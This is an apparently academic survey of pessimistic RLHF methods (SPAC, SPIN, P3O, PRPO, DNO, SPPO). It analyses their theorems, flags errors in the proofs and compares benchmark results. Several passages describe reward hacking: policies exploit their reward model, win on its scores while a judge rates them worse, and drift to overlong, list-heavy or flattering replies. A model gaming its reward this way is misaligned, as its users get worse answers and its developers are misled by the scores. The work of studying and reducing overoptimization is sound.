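The two-step algorithm has practical drawbacks. Ji and colleagues point out that it needs a reward model in memory alongside the policy, that nobody can compute the exponential update exactly for a language model, and that training two models at different speeds can be unstable. They remove the separate critic with the DPO identity. Rearranging the mirror-descent step gives

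f_t(y) = η log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) + η log Z_t,

where Z_t is again the normalizing constant. It cancels, as in DPO, because both parts of the critic's objective depend only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt. The critic's problem then becomes a problem about the next policy, which minimizes the average of

η log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η log(π(y')/π_t(y'))

plus λ times the average of

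−log σ(η log(π(y_w)/π_t(y_w)) − η log(π(y_l)/π_t(y_l))).

Here y is a fresh sample from π_t and y' is a reference response to the same prompt. A single minimization both selects the critic and updates the policy. SPAC is self-play because one network is both critic and policy, and it trains against samples from its previous version. SPAC does not use a preference model to compare two policies.

The loss lowers the log-ratio of the policy's own recent samples. A lower log-ratio means a lower reward from the critic, so the policy that follows from that reward gives those samples less probability. The label term counteracts this for samples that resemble preferred responses.

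DPO and a version of SPIN are limiting cases of SPAC. If λ goes to infinity and training runs for one round from the reference policy, only the label term matters and SPAC becomes DPO. If λ = 0, the labels drop out and SPAC becomes a version of SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. SPIN needs only demonstrations, meaning prompts with good responses. In every round, it trains the model to prefer the demonstrations to the model's own samples, usually by applying a log-sigmoid to the difference in log-ratios.

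With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, a round of this usual version gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · (π_demo(y)/π_t(y))^(1/η),

where π_demo is the distribution of the demonstrations. The policy stops changing once it equals π_demo, so SPIN can match the demonstrations but has no signal for improving on them. SPAC's labels provide that signal.

### The theorem

Ji and colleagues prove that SPAC approaches the highest achievable reward under single-policy coverage, where the policy to be covered is the best one, π*. The proof assumes that labels follow a Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward is one the critic can represent, and that all rewards lie between −R and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward of SPAC's output falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

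C_opt·κ·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R·√(c_KL/T).

|Π| is the number of policies in the class, which the proof takes to be finite, and c_KL is the KL divergence of π* from the initial policy. The first two terms are statistical errors and shrink with more comparisons. The last is an optimization error and shrinks with more rounds.

C_opt is a coverage coefficient. For a candidate reward f, let Δ(y, y') be its error on a reward difference, [r*(y) − r*(y')] − [f(y) − f(y')]. Then C_opt² is the largest value, over all candidates f, of

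(E[Δ(y, y')] for y from π* and y' from π_ref)² / E[Δ(y, y')²] for y and y' from π_ref.

The coefficient C_opt is small if every reward function that is accurate on the data is also accurate on the best policy's responses. It is never larger than the square root of the highest ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y). If the best response makes up 1% of the reference policy's output, C_opt is at most 10. It can be much smaller if the critic generalizes well from similar responses.

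The factor κ reflects how little information a label gives about the rewards when one response is far better than the other. A response that wins 99% of comparisons and one that wins 99.9% look almost the same in the data, but their reward advantages differ by 2.3. Ji and colleagues define κ as 1 divided by the smallest slope of the sigmoid on [−R, R], which is about 150 for R = 5. This understates the problem, because two rewards between −5 and 5 can differ by up to 10. Using the smallest slope on [−10, 10] gives a κ of about 22,000.

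These factors make the bound uninformative at practical scales. With C_opt = 2, κ = 150, δ = 0.05, 60,000 comparisons and a class of only 1,100 policies, the first term is about 3.9, ignoring the constant, on a reward scale from −5 to 5. A network with billions of parameters represents far more policies. The optimization error is also large. If the best response is 100 tokens long and the initial policy gives each token a probability of about 37%, then c_KL = 100. After three rounds, the error term is about 29, nearly three times the reward range. The theorem is more useful for understanding how the error scales and which policies the data need to cover.

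The proof also contains a lemma that does not hold as written. It bounds the squared error of every candidate reward by a quantity that goes to zero as the dataset grows, which can't be true of candidates that fit the labels badly. The correct bound adds κ² times a term for how much worse the candidate fits the labels than the true reward does. The theorem's rate still holds after this correction, but λ then needs to be of order C_opt·κ·√n, up to a logarithmic factor. The paper's formula divides by κ instead of multiplying by it. With the numbers above, the paper's formula gives a λ of about 1 and the corrected one gives about 23,000, again ignoring constants.

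### From theorem to code

The program that Ji and colleagues ran differs from the algorithm that they analysed in several ways.

| | Theorem | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that counts | uniform mixture over rounds | the policy from each single round |
| Weight λ | grows like √n | 1.0 |
| Comparison with reference responses | difference in average reward | log-sigmoid of the reward difference |
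| Size of rewards | at most R | no explicit limit |
| Each round's minimization | exact, on all comparisons | two passes over a third of them |

Ji and colleagues explain the small λ as a matter of numerical stability. They describe the theoretical value as huge, and √n alone is about 245 for 60,000 comparisons. To keep the labels influential without such a large weight, they replaced the comparison term with

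−log σ(½η log(π(y_w)/π_t(y_w)) + ½η log(π(y_l)/π_t(y_l)) − η log(π(y)/π_t(y))).

The log-sigmoid also solves a more basic problem, which is that the original loss has no minimum when rewards are unlimited. If a fresh sample resembles nothing in the data, the network can reduce the loss indefinitely by pushing the sample's probability towards zero, and no finite λ prevents this. The log-sigmoid version can't fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the difference grows. At a difference of 5, the gradient is about 1% of its value at zero. Using the log-sigmoid changes the game that the theorem describes, since the critic no longer minimizes a difference in average rewards.

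The new term uses the average of the chosen and rejected responses as its baseline. This matches the theory better than the published pseudocode, which uses only the chosen response. The proof treats chosen responses and samples from the reference policy as equal, but chosen responses have higher rewards on average because they won their comparisons. Averaging over both responses in a pair avoids this bias.

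Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, study a similar game between a policy and a reward model. They argue that the game has no statistical guarantee if the label loss enters without a multiplier. This objection doesn't apply to SPAC's theorem, which includes a multiplier, but it does apply to a run with λ = 1. Kang and Oh instead penalize how far the critic's reward differences stray from those of the best-fitting reward model, averaged over unlabelled pairs. Their bound contains the same kind of factor κ. They tested the method on continuous control tasks, not language models.

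Huang, Xie and colleagues place SPAC among the algorithms that are "not feasible to implement in a way that is faithful to theory". The table supports that judgement. The theorem motivates the loss, but none of its guarantees apply to the model that Ji and colleagues trained.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* argues that adversarial methods built on DPO, including SPAC, are too pessimistic because they keep a KL penalty. This criticism only partly applies to SPAC, because its KL term limits how far each step moves from the previous policy, and its theorem compares the output with the policy that would be best without any penalty. With only three rounds, though, the starting model still limits how far the policy can move.

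The alternative in that paper, called PET, keeps the critic as a separate reward model. Its objective is almost the same as SPAC's, but its policy is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. This policy needs no training of its own because it uses the reward model being trained to select responses. In a summarization test, pessimistic fine-tuning of the reward model raised the win rate of best-of-n sampling against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. PET's experiments compared it with DPO, RPO and χPO, but not with SPAC.

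### The Mistral experiment

Ji and colleagues tested SPAC on a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The preference data were about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, each with a chosen and a rejected response. GPT-4 had judged the responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. SPAC ran for three rounds on 20,000 prompts each. In each round, the current policy generated one response per prompt, and training then made two passes over the data.

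The baselines were DPO, trained for two passes over the full dataset, and SPIN, run for three rounds with the chosen responses as demonstrations. All models were then evaluated on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The table shows the average score and the scores on the three tests where the models differed most.

| Model | Average of six tests | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
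| Starting model | 60.10 | 43.03 | 39.65 | 58.11 |
| DPO | 61.95 | 49.52 | 36.01 | 62.20 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 62.68 | 57.66 | 38.97 | 59.98 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.34 | 54.49 | 41.24 | 58.87 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 60.57 | 53.97 | 34.87 | 57.59 |
| SPAC, round 1 | 63.05 | 54.43 | 38.67 | 62.20 |
| SPAC, round 2 | 64.35 | 55.54 | 41.55 | 64.33 |
| SPAC, round 3 | 64.47 | 55.78 | 40.86 | 65.10 |

SPAC's final average is 2.5 points above DPO's and 1.8 above SPIN's best. It also beats the 62.29 scored by Zephyr-7B, a publicly released model that its developers trained with DPO from the same starting point and dataset. Ji and colleagues never evaluated the mixture that the theorem is about, which picks the starting model or one of the three trained models at random for each question. Its expected average is about 63.0, still above DPO and slightly above the best SPIN round.

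About three quarters of SPAC's lead over DPO comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems. On GSM8K, SPAC gained only 1.2 points over the starting model, while DPO lost 3.6. UltraFeedback contains no math problems, and Ji and colleagues suggest that pessimism reduced overfitting to it, and that the model therefore lost less of its earlier ability.

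The experiment can't confirm this explanation. All runs used a single random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so even for a fixed model, a score near 40% has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. The experiment also has no run that isolates the critic's effect by removing the comparison term from SPAC, which would leave three rounds of DPO on the same splits, each starting from the latest policy. Without that run, some of the gain may come from repeated rounds alone.

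The comparison term might also help for a reason unrelated to pessimism. It raises the probability of stored responses, both chosen and rejected, relative to the model's own. Ji and colleagues note that models much stronger than theirs wrote those responses, so the term partly trains the model to imitate stronger models. SPIN has the same advantage and scored lower, which suggests that imitation is not the whole explanation.

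The benchmark doesn't test the theory well. Five of its six tests score the probabilities that a model assigns to given answers, and only GSM8K requires it to generate a solution. The average includes no human preferences, win rates against other models, or measure of whether open-ended answers improved. The benchmark also doesn't compare the critic's reward with true quality during training, which a test of overoptimization would need to do. The results show that SPAC can improve a small model's scores on knowledge and reasoning tests, but they provide little evidence about whether its pessimism prevents overoptimization as intended.

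### Self-play fine-tuning as imitation

SPAC's comparison term inherits some of SPIN's weaknesses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, analyse SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation learning, which trains a reward function to distinguish demonstrations from the model's output and trains the model to get a high reward. At equilibrium, no reward function can distinguish the model's output from the demonstrations.

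Li and colleagues prove that a general version of this procedure converges, with a duality gap of at most a constant times R_max²/√K after K rounds. The duality gap measures how much either side could still gain by changing its choice, and R_max is the largest possible reward. The result covers the linear version of the game and averages over all rounds. They acknowledge that practitioners use the last model instead, and that a guarantee for it would need stronger assumptions.

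The dependence on R_max is a problem for SPIN because its implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π_k(y)), has no upper or lower limit. When Li and colleagues trained models with SPIN, the size of its gradients started near 10⁴ and then collapsed to about 10⁻⁴. They propose a squared loss that pulls the implicit reward towards a fixed positive value on demonstrations and a fixed negative value on the model's own samples. With this loss, gradients stayed between about 10 and 100. SPAC's theorem also assumes bounded rewards, which its code doesn't enforce, so the same concern applies, although Li and colleagues did not test SPAC.

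SPIN's average score fell after the first round in the Mistral comparison by Ji and colleagues, but this may reflect the data or settings more than the method. In newer experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and a Mistral-7B model on 50,000 demonstrations, with five seeds, and evaluated them on four tests that also appear in the Open LLM Leaderboard. SPIN's average rose in every round for Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. Still, SPIN was not a strong baseline in these runs either, since its average after three rounds was within 0.2 points of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on all three models. The squared loss beat supervised fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.8 points.

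### Why the critic can't represent a cycle

Everything that Ji and colleagues prove about SPAC depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption, and changing the proof alone would not remove it. The assumption is built into the loss. For any two responses, the label term models the log-odds that y beats y' as

h(y, y') = η log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η log(π(y')/π_t(y')).

Each log-ratio appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign around a cycle of three responses, so

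h(A, B) + h(B, C) + h(C, A) = 0.

In the 0.7 cycle, each of these log-odds should be log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so they should sum to about 2.54. No policy can produce this sum, however large the network. On balanced data, the best fit predicts only ties. Its average loss is 0.693 per comparison, compared with 0.611 for the true probabilities, and more data won't eliminate the difference.

On unbalanced data, the fit can rank a response highest only because of how often each response occurs. Suppose the data policy answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. The best Bradley–Terry fit then gives C a reward about 0.2 above A's and 0.4 above B's, because C tends to beat A and most of C's comparisons are against A. With a large λ and enough rounds, SPAC would answer C almost every time, even though C loses to B in 70% of comparisons. Pessimism can't correct this, because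 the data already cover all three responses and the error comes from the critic's Bradley–Terry form.

The limitation applies only to using log-ratios to predict labels. Direct Nash Optimization avoids it by fitting log-ratios to win rates against the current policy. But those win rates must come from a model that takes both responses as input, and in a pessimistic version that model must be the adversary.

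## How does the adversary become a pairwise preference model?

P3O (Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization) uses a pairwise preference model as the adversary. The policy learns to win comparisons, while the preference model that predicts the winners learns to predict that the policy loses, as far as the human labels allow. Gupta and colleagues derive P3O from their restricted pessimistic game, in which the rival may use only responses that the data cover. They replace each part of the game that they can't compute with one that they can, and several of these replacements invalidate the game's guarantee.

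### From a covered rival to a penalized rival

The definition of a covered rival depends on how much the plausible preference functions disagree about every pair of policies, which nobody can check for a language model. Gupta and colleagues therefore let the rival choose any policy but charge it for moving away from the data policy:

max over π of min over p in P of min over π' of [p(π, π') − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + (1 − α)β·KL(π'‖π_ref) + αβ·KL(π'‖π_data)].

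The number α, between 0 and 1, divides the rival's penalty between the reference policy and the data policy. Setting α = 0 recovers the original pessimistic game, where the rival has only the usual KL penalty.

The derivation first loses the guarantee here, because the bound on win rates against covered policies assumed a hard limit on the rival, and a penalty only discourages uncovered responses. With α = 1 and β = 0.01, a rival that always gives a response with a data probability of one in a million incurs a penalty of about 0.14, so it benefits if the response raises its win rate by more than that. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the step is lossy.

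### Solving for the rival

For a fixed policy and preference function, the rival's problem has an exact solution, by the same algebra as the DPO identity:

π'(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−α) · π_data(y)^α · exp(−p(π, y)/β).

The rival starts from a blend of the reference and data policies, π_mix, and shifts towards responses that beat the policy. Substituting this solution into the game leaves, up to a constant,

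max over π of min over p in P of {−β log E[exp(−p(π, y)/β)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)}, with y drawn from π_mix.

The first term is a soft minimum of the policy's win rate. Suppose the policy wins 80% of the time against half of the blend's responses and 40% against the other half. Its average win rate is 60%. The soft minimum is 58% at β = 1, 47% at β = 0.1 and 41% at β = 0.01, so a smaller β means a stronger adversary.

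The published statement of this result omits the β in front of the logarithm, although the proof keeps it. Without the β, the policy's own KL penalty is too weak relative to the win rate by a factor of 1/β, or ten at β = 0.1.

This step is exact if the rival can be any distribution, but the result is hard to train with. The logarithm is outside the average, so an estimate from a few sampled responses is biased. At small β, the value also depends almost entirely on the few responses that are hardest to beat, which a small sample will usually miss.

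### Replacing the rival with a moving average

Gupta and colleagues get rid of the logarithm with a variational bound, a standard technique for replacing an expectation that is hard to compute. For any policy ν,

−β log E[exp(−p(π, y)/β)] ≤ p(π, ν) + β·KL(ν‖π_mix).

The left side is the policy's score against the best possible rival, and the right side is its score against the rival ν. The two are equal only if ν is the exact solution above. The last term doesn't depend on the policy or the preference function, so the algorithm drops it and trains the policy to beat ν.

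P3O sets ν to π̄, a moving average of the policy's past versions, blended with the data policy if α is above 0. Past versions of the policy are a natural approximation to the exact rival because the exact rival has the same form as a self-play update that starts from the reference policy. But the algorithm doesn't ensure that the moving average is close to the exact rival.

P3O now maximizes an upper bound, which a policy can raise without improving its actual score. In the 0.7 cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the moving average always answers A, the policy can reach a win rate of 0.7 by always answering C, although a rival that answers B would hold it to 0.3. The moving average will eventually shift towards C, and the policy will then be able to raise its win rate by answering B. This is ordinary self-play, which tends to circle the equilibrium.

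Dropping the last term also removes the opponent's penalty. When α = 0, nothing in the remaining objective encourages the opponent to stay near responses that the data cover, so it does so only if the policy does.

### Turning the uncertainty set into a penalty

The preference function still has to come from the uncertainty set P around the best fit p̂. Gupta and colleagues first replace this constraint with a penalty on the label loss, weighted by λ. To avoid loading the labelled dataset during policy training, they then penalize distance from p̂ instead. The final objective is

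max over π of min over p of [p(π, π̄_α) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + λ·KL_data(p̂‖p)],

where π̄_α ∝ π̄^(1−α) · π_data^α is the opponent. KL_data(p̂‖p) is the average, over pairs of responses from the data policy, of

p̂ log(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) log((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)).

Both the objective and the pseudocode in the paper have a minus sign before λ. This must be a misprint, because the preference model minimizes the objective, and with a minus sign it could do so by contradicting the labels.

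The penalty leaves the adversary little room on familiar pairs and a lot on rare ones. Suppose the fitted model gives y a 70% chance of beating y', the policy always answers y, and the opponent always answers y'. With λ = 32, the value used for summarization, the adversary's best choice depends on how common the pair is under the data policy:

| Share of this pair among pairs from the data policy | Adversary's win probability for y |
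|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 |

These numbers assume that the model can change its prediction for one pair without affecting the others, which a neural network can't do.

The original guarantee also requires the uncertainty set to contain the true preference function. Gupta and colleagues chose λ by trying several values, so the adversary's range may not include that function. Anchoring to p̂ further assumes that the fitted model is accurate on responses from the data policy.

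### One training step

The policy and the moving average both start as copies of the reference policy, and the adversary starts as a copy of p̂. With α = 0, each step works as follows.

1. For each prompt in the batch, the policy writes a response y and the moving average writes a response y'.
2. The current preference model predicts p(y, y'), the probability that y wins.
3. The policy takes a gradient step that changes the log-probability of y in proportion to p(y, y') − 1/2 − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). This is the form that Munos and colleagues use for self-play with a fixed preference model.
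4. The preference model takes a gradient step that lowers p(y, y'), while the λ penalty holds its predictions near p̂ on responses like those in the data.
5. The moving average becomes γπ + (1 − γ)π̄. Gupta and colleagues set γ = 0.0025, so the average reaches back roughly 400 steps.

This procedure has no convergence proof. The policy and the preference model take gradient steps in opposite directions on the same objective, and two neural networks trained this way can cycle or diverge. The last-iterate theorem of Munos and colleagues doesn't apply, because it assumes a fixed preference function, a policy that stores a separate probability for every response, and a different opponent.

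### How the adversary resists change

The moving average determines what kind of pessimism P3O provides. If p(y, y') = 1 − p(y', y) holds exactly, the payoff p(π, π̄) changes with the prediction p(y, y') at the rate

π(y)·π̄(y') − π(y')·π̄(y).

This is positive when the policy favours y over y' more strongly than the moving average does. The adversary therefore lowers the predicted win rate of whichever response has recently become more common.

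Consider again the response D, which people prefer only 20% of the time but which the fitted model expects to win 90% of the time. Suppose there is just one familiar response, A, and no labels involving D. Let s be the adversary's probability that D beats A, and let d and d̄ be the shares of D in the policy and in the moving average. In each step the adversary lowers s by η_p(d − d̄), where η_p is its learning rate, and d̄ rises by γ(d − d̄). The two changes are proportional, so at every step t

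s_t = s_0 − (η_p/γ)·(d̄_t − d̄_0).

If we ignore the small KL penalty, D's share of the policy's output grows as long as s is above 1/2. If D starts at 1% and the policy changes slowly, its share settles at 5% when η_p/γ = 10 and at 1.4% when η_p/γ = 100. If the ratio is below about 0.4, s never falls to 1/2 and D's share rises to 100%.

In this idealized case, the two learning rates determine how much D the policy produces. Neither people's true opinion of D nor λ has any effect, because no label involves D. In a real network, the adversary's predictions generalize, so lowering the win rate of one strange response also lowers the win rates of similar ones, while the λ penalty protects responses that resemble the data. A learning rate for network weights also doesn't translate directly into changes in win probability, so the percentages are only illustrative.

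The pressure on the preference model also fades when the policy stops changing. The moving average converges to the policy, so the payoff becomes 1/2 regardless of the model's predictions, and the λ penalty returns the model to p̂ on familiar pairs. On unfamiliar pairs, its predictions stay as they were. The policy is then in equilibrium with one particular preference model, which is weaker than being safe against every function in the uncertainty set.

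If α were positive, the opponent would always include some pull towards the data policy, so the adversary would keep lowering s until the policy produced D no more often than the data policy does.

### Why the coverage restriction remains untested

All the reported language-model results use α = 0. Gupta and colleagues explain that α doesn't affect P3O in these tasks because the reference and data policies are similar. That is correct for the game in which the rival is solved exactly, because blending two identical policies changes nothing. But the algorithm they ran would blend the data policy with the moving average, and α matters once that average moves away from the reference policy during training.

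Their hyperparameter list for summarization includes α values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, but they chose 0 and report no results for the others. There is indirect evidence that a pull towards the starting policy can help. When Munos and colleagues trained summarization policies using a fixed preference model, the policy trained against an opponent with a 12.5% weight on the reference policy beat the pure self-play policy in 59% of comparisons.

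The KL penalty can't substitute for a coverage restriction in these runs. With β = 10⁻⁵, an exactly solved rival would incur a penalty of only 0.01 even for a response with probability e^(−1000) under the reference policy. The experiments therefore test an adversarial preference model combined with a moving-average opponent, but not whether restricting the rival to covered responses improves a language model.

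The only test of the restriction is the brute-force search over games with three responses, one of which, y₃, is rarely sampled. Gupta and colleagues searched nine of these games, whose Nash policies choose y₃ with probabilities ranging from 0% to 100%. For each setting, they drew 500 response pairs, simulated the labels, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The search tried 11 values for each probability and compared α = 0.1 with α = 0 and with a method that treats the fitted preferences as correct.

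Two features of the search make it easier than real training. First, it uses the smallest uncertainty set that contains the true preferences, which a developer doesn't know. Second, when the data policy never produces y₃, any α above 0 makes the penalty infinite and bans the rival from using y₃. Language models give every possible text some probability, so this ban never applies to them. At a sampling rate of 1%, for example, α = 0.1 only reduces the weight of y₃ relative to y₁ in the blend by about a third. The search also skips the moving average and gradient training, so it tests only the objective, not the algorithm.

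### Summarization results

The first language task was TL;DR, in which a model summarizes Reddit posts. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The preference and reward models had 3 billion parameters each. Gupta and colleagues note that using a larger model as the judge is a common way to reduce reward hacking, so the baselines were also partly protected against it.

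The three main baselines, none of them pessimistic, were DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning method that makes responses with high predicted rewards more likely. Nash-EMA, from Munos and colleagues, trains the policy against a moving average of its past parameters and uses a fixed preference model.

Nash-EMA is the most informative comparison, because P3O with α = 0 and an infinite λ is essentially the same algorithm. But the two runs also used different KL penalties, so a difference in their results doesn't isolate the adversary's effect.

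Training lasted 20,000 steps, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much larger language model, judged the results. It compared each pair of summaries in both orders to cancel any preference for either position. The table gives win rates for each method's best checkpoint, along with results for the second task, helpfulness, under two instructions to the judge.

| Comparison | Summarization | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, concise answers preferred |
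|---|---|---|---|
| P3O against DPO | 65% | 69% | 60% |
| P3O against REINFORCE | 63% | 54% | 60% |
| P3O against Nash-EMA | 66% | 33% | 59% |
| P3O against PRPO | 53% | 59% | 51% |
| PRPO against DPO | 60% | 62% | 59% |
| PRPO against REINFORCE | 58% | 46% | 59% |
| PRPO against Nash-EMA | 58% | 24% | 58% |

PRPO, Pessimistic Reward-based Policy Optimization, is the version of P3O with a reward model in place of the pairwise preference model.

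P3O beat all three baselines on summarization, and its lead over each was larger at the end of training. The final P3O policy won 72% of comparisons with DPO, 70% with Nash-EMA and 65% with REINFORCE. It also won 67% of comparisons with PDPO, a pessimistic variant of DPO.

The clearest evidence that P3O resists overoptimization comes from varying the KL penalty. With β = 10⁻⁵, which is almost no penalty, P3O's win rate against the reference policy didn't decline. DPO and REINFORCE both degraded badly at that setting, and their best results came at β = 1 and β = 0.1. With β at 0.01 or 0.001, REINFORCE's win rate stayed close to 100% according to its own reward model but kept falling according to Gemini.

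The methods also hacked the preference data in different ways. DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA all drifted towards summaries much longer than those in the dataset, whereas P3O and PRPO converged to the average length of the preferred summaries. Gupta and colleagues report that REINFORCE produced its overlong summaries at a lower KL divergence from the reference policy than P3O, which would support their argument against relying on a KL penalty. But according to the caption of the plot they cite, the pessimistic methods had the lower divergence, so the finding is uncertain.

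The judge's instructions describe a rater who prefers "very short and high quality summaries", so a method that keeps summaries short has an advantage in this comparison apart from their quality. In one of the published examples, a woman who had a baby a year ago asks why running now hurts her pelvis and knees. P3O's summary is shorter than Nash-EMA's but leaves out the baby, which matters for anyone giving advice. Gupta and colleagues report no summarization results from a judge without the preference for short texts.

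Tuning may also have helped P3O. The summarization settings for P3O and PRPO cover seven values of λ, five of α and two learning rates, or 70 combinations if the team tried them all, compared with seven values of β for each baseline. The team chose settings using scores from the same Gemini judge that produced the final results. Policy training used no new labels, but choosing λ relied on outside judgements that a developer with only the fixed dataset wouldn't have.

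Nash-EMA may also be a weak example of self-play without pessimism. In the summarization test by Munos and colleagues, a policy that played against a mixture of itself and the reference policy beat two Nash-EMA policies in 61% and 73% of comparisons. The researchers hadn't tuned each method separately, but comparing P3O with this stronger method would have been useful.

### Helpfulness results

The second task was to write the assistant's next reply in conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. The policy, reward model and preference model were all 8-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, and λ was 64. The tuning was more even than in the first task, with four combinations listed for P3O and six values of β for each baseline.

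When the judge was asked only which reply was more helpful, Nash-EMA beat P3O in 67% of comparisons and PRPO in 76%. PRPO also lost narrowly to REINFORCE, although Gupta and colleagues name Nash-EMA as the only exception to the success of the pessimistic methods.

They attribute Nash-EMA's win to length and formatting. Replies from Nash-EMA and REINFORCE were about 40% to 50% longer than those from P3O and PRPO. REINFORCE formatted nearly every reply as a list, and Nash-EMA did so more than half the time, while P3O and PRPO used lists at a rate closer to that in the data. When the judge was told to prefer helpful replies that were not too wordy, P3O beat Nash-EMA in 59% of comparisons.

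Some published examples support this explanation, although Gupta and colleagues say they picked the examples by hand. In one conversation, the user says thank you after receiving photos of a lake. P3O replies "You're welcome. I'm glad I could help." Nash-EMA responds with a paragraph about the Caspian Sea. REINFORCE often opens with "You are correct", even when the user has only asked how to zoom with a digital camera.

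Still, longer replies aren't always worse. Someone asking about healthy lunches may want more than a few suggestions, and the first judge may have preferred Nash-EMA's replies for good reasons. One sentence of instructions to the judge reverses the ranking of P3O and Nash-EMA, so the ranking depends on what "helpful" means. People would have to settle that, and none took part in the evaluation. The summarization result has the same weakness, because the judge that favoured P3O there was also told to favour short texts.

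In the experiments, P3O avoided some exaggerated habits that the baselines learned from the same data. It's less clear whether its responses are better overall. The published confidence intervals cover the judge's evaluations but not differences between training runs, so we also don't know how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training.

### Does the preference model need to be general?

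Comparing P3O with PRPO shows how much of P3O's performance depends on allowing general preferences. PRPO keeps P3O's moving-average opponent, both penalties and the training procedure, but replaces p(y, y') with σ(r(y) − r(y')), where the adversary controls the reward r. This imposes the Bradley–Terry assumption, so PRPO can't represent cyclic preferences.

P3O beat PRPO in 53% of summarization comparisons and 59% of helpfulness comparisons, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that general preference models are better. When the judge preferred concise answers, P3O's win rate fell to 51%. The corresponding comparison without pessimism is between Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model, and REINFORCE. Nash-EMA won 51% on summarization, 71% on helpfulness and 55% when the judge preferred concise answers. In both comparisons, the preference model helped most when the judge had no instruction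 about length.

Even a reliable advantage wouldn't show that cycles matter, because a pairwise model processes both responses together and can compare them point by point. It may therefore predict labels more accurately even if people's preferences follow a single ranking. Separating the two explanations would require measuring how often the human labels form cycles, or training on data with known cycles. Gupta and colleagues did neither with language models.

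Pessimism itself helped in both versions. PRPO beat REINFORCE, the non-pessimistic method with a reward model, in 58% of summarization comparisons and 59% of helpfulness comparisons with the concise judge. Part of this gain may come from the payoff, because REINFORCE maximizes the reward while PRPO maximizes a win rate. If a reward model mistakenly raises a response's advantage from 2 to 6, the reward rises by 4, but the predicted win rate rises only from 88% to just under 100%. When the payoff is a win rate, the policy therefore gains less from extreme rewards, even without an adversary.

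Changing PRPO's payoff from the win rate to the log-odds of winning makes it closely resemble SPAC, whose adversary is a critic that assigns rewards. The expected payoff is then E[r(y) − r(y')], the difference in average reward between the policy and its opponent. Fixing the opponent at the reference policy gives nearly the same quantity that SPAC's critic minimizes. PRPO's success with almost no KL penalty also agrees with the finding in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that a pessimistic reward model can make the penalty unnecessary.

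*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a similar game outside the offline setting. It trains a policy against a reward model restricted to a confidence set built from preference data, but it collects more preferences during training. These new labels can correct the adversary where it scores a good response too low. P3O gets no new labels, so if it wrongly marks down an unfamiliar response that people would have liked, the error may never be corrected.

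## How can pessimism be written into a direct, Nash-style loss?

P3O trains two opposed networks, which can be unstable. A direct loss avoids this. The policy samples responses, a preference model scores them, and the policy fits its log-ratios to the scores by supervised learning. The best-known losses of this kind contain no pessimism, but changing the penalty for moving away from the reference policy can add it.

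### Win rates as regression targets

In the self-play update, a response's log-ratio depends on its win rate against the current policy, p(y, π_t), which is a single number even when preferences cycle. In the 0.7 cycle, A, B and C had win rates of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.55 against a policy that favours A. The differences A minus B, B minus C and C minus A are 0.05, −0.10 and 0.05. They sum to zero, so a policy's log-ratios can match them exactly. The cycle still affects training, because the win rates change whenever the policy does.

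Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), by Rosset and colleagues, compares two responses so that the normalizing constant Z_t cancels, as in DPO. It minimizes the cross-entropy between

σ(p(y, π_t) − p(y', π_t)) and σ(η log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η log(π(y')/π_t(y'))),

which is smallest when the two differences agree. The average of the resulting policies provably approaches the Nash policy.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* that the DNO experiments used the ordinary DPO loss instead. The training data also included GPT-4's answers. This version raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7% to 33%. On that benchmark, an automated judge estimates how often a model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's, and the length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

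The method that Wu and colleagues propose, SPPO, fits one response at a time. Its loss is the average, over samples from π_t, of

(log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − (p(y, π_t) − 1/2)/η)².

Here 1/(2η) replaces log Z_t. This is exact when every response has a win rate of 1/2 and a good approximation when the steps are small, since a policy's average win rate against itself is always 1/2. SPPO gives each response its own target because a pairwise loss fixes only the gap between two log-ratios, so training can lower the probability of the preferred response as long as the other falls further. The drawback is that estimating win rates from K samples per prompt takes on the order of K² calls to the preference model.

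Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, remove the win-rate estimate altogether. Their algorithm, INPO, also keeps a KL penalty towards the reference policy, with weight β. For two responses, define

h(y, y') = log(π(y)/π(y')) − (β/η) log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')) − (1 − β/η) log(π_t(y)/π_t(y')).

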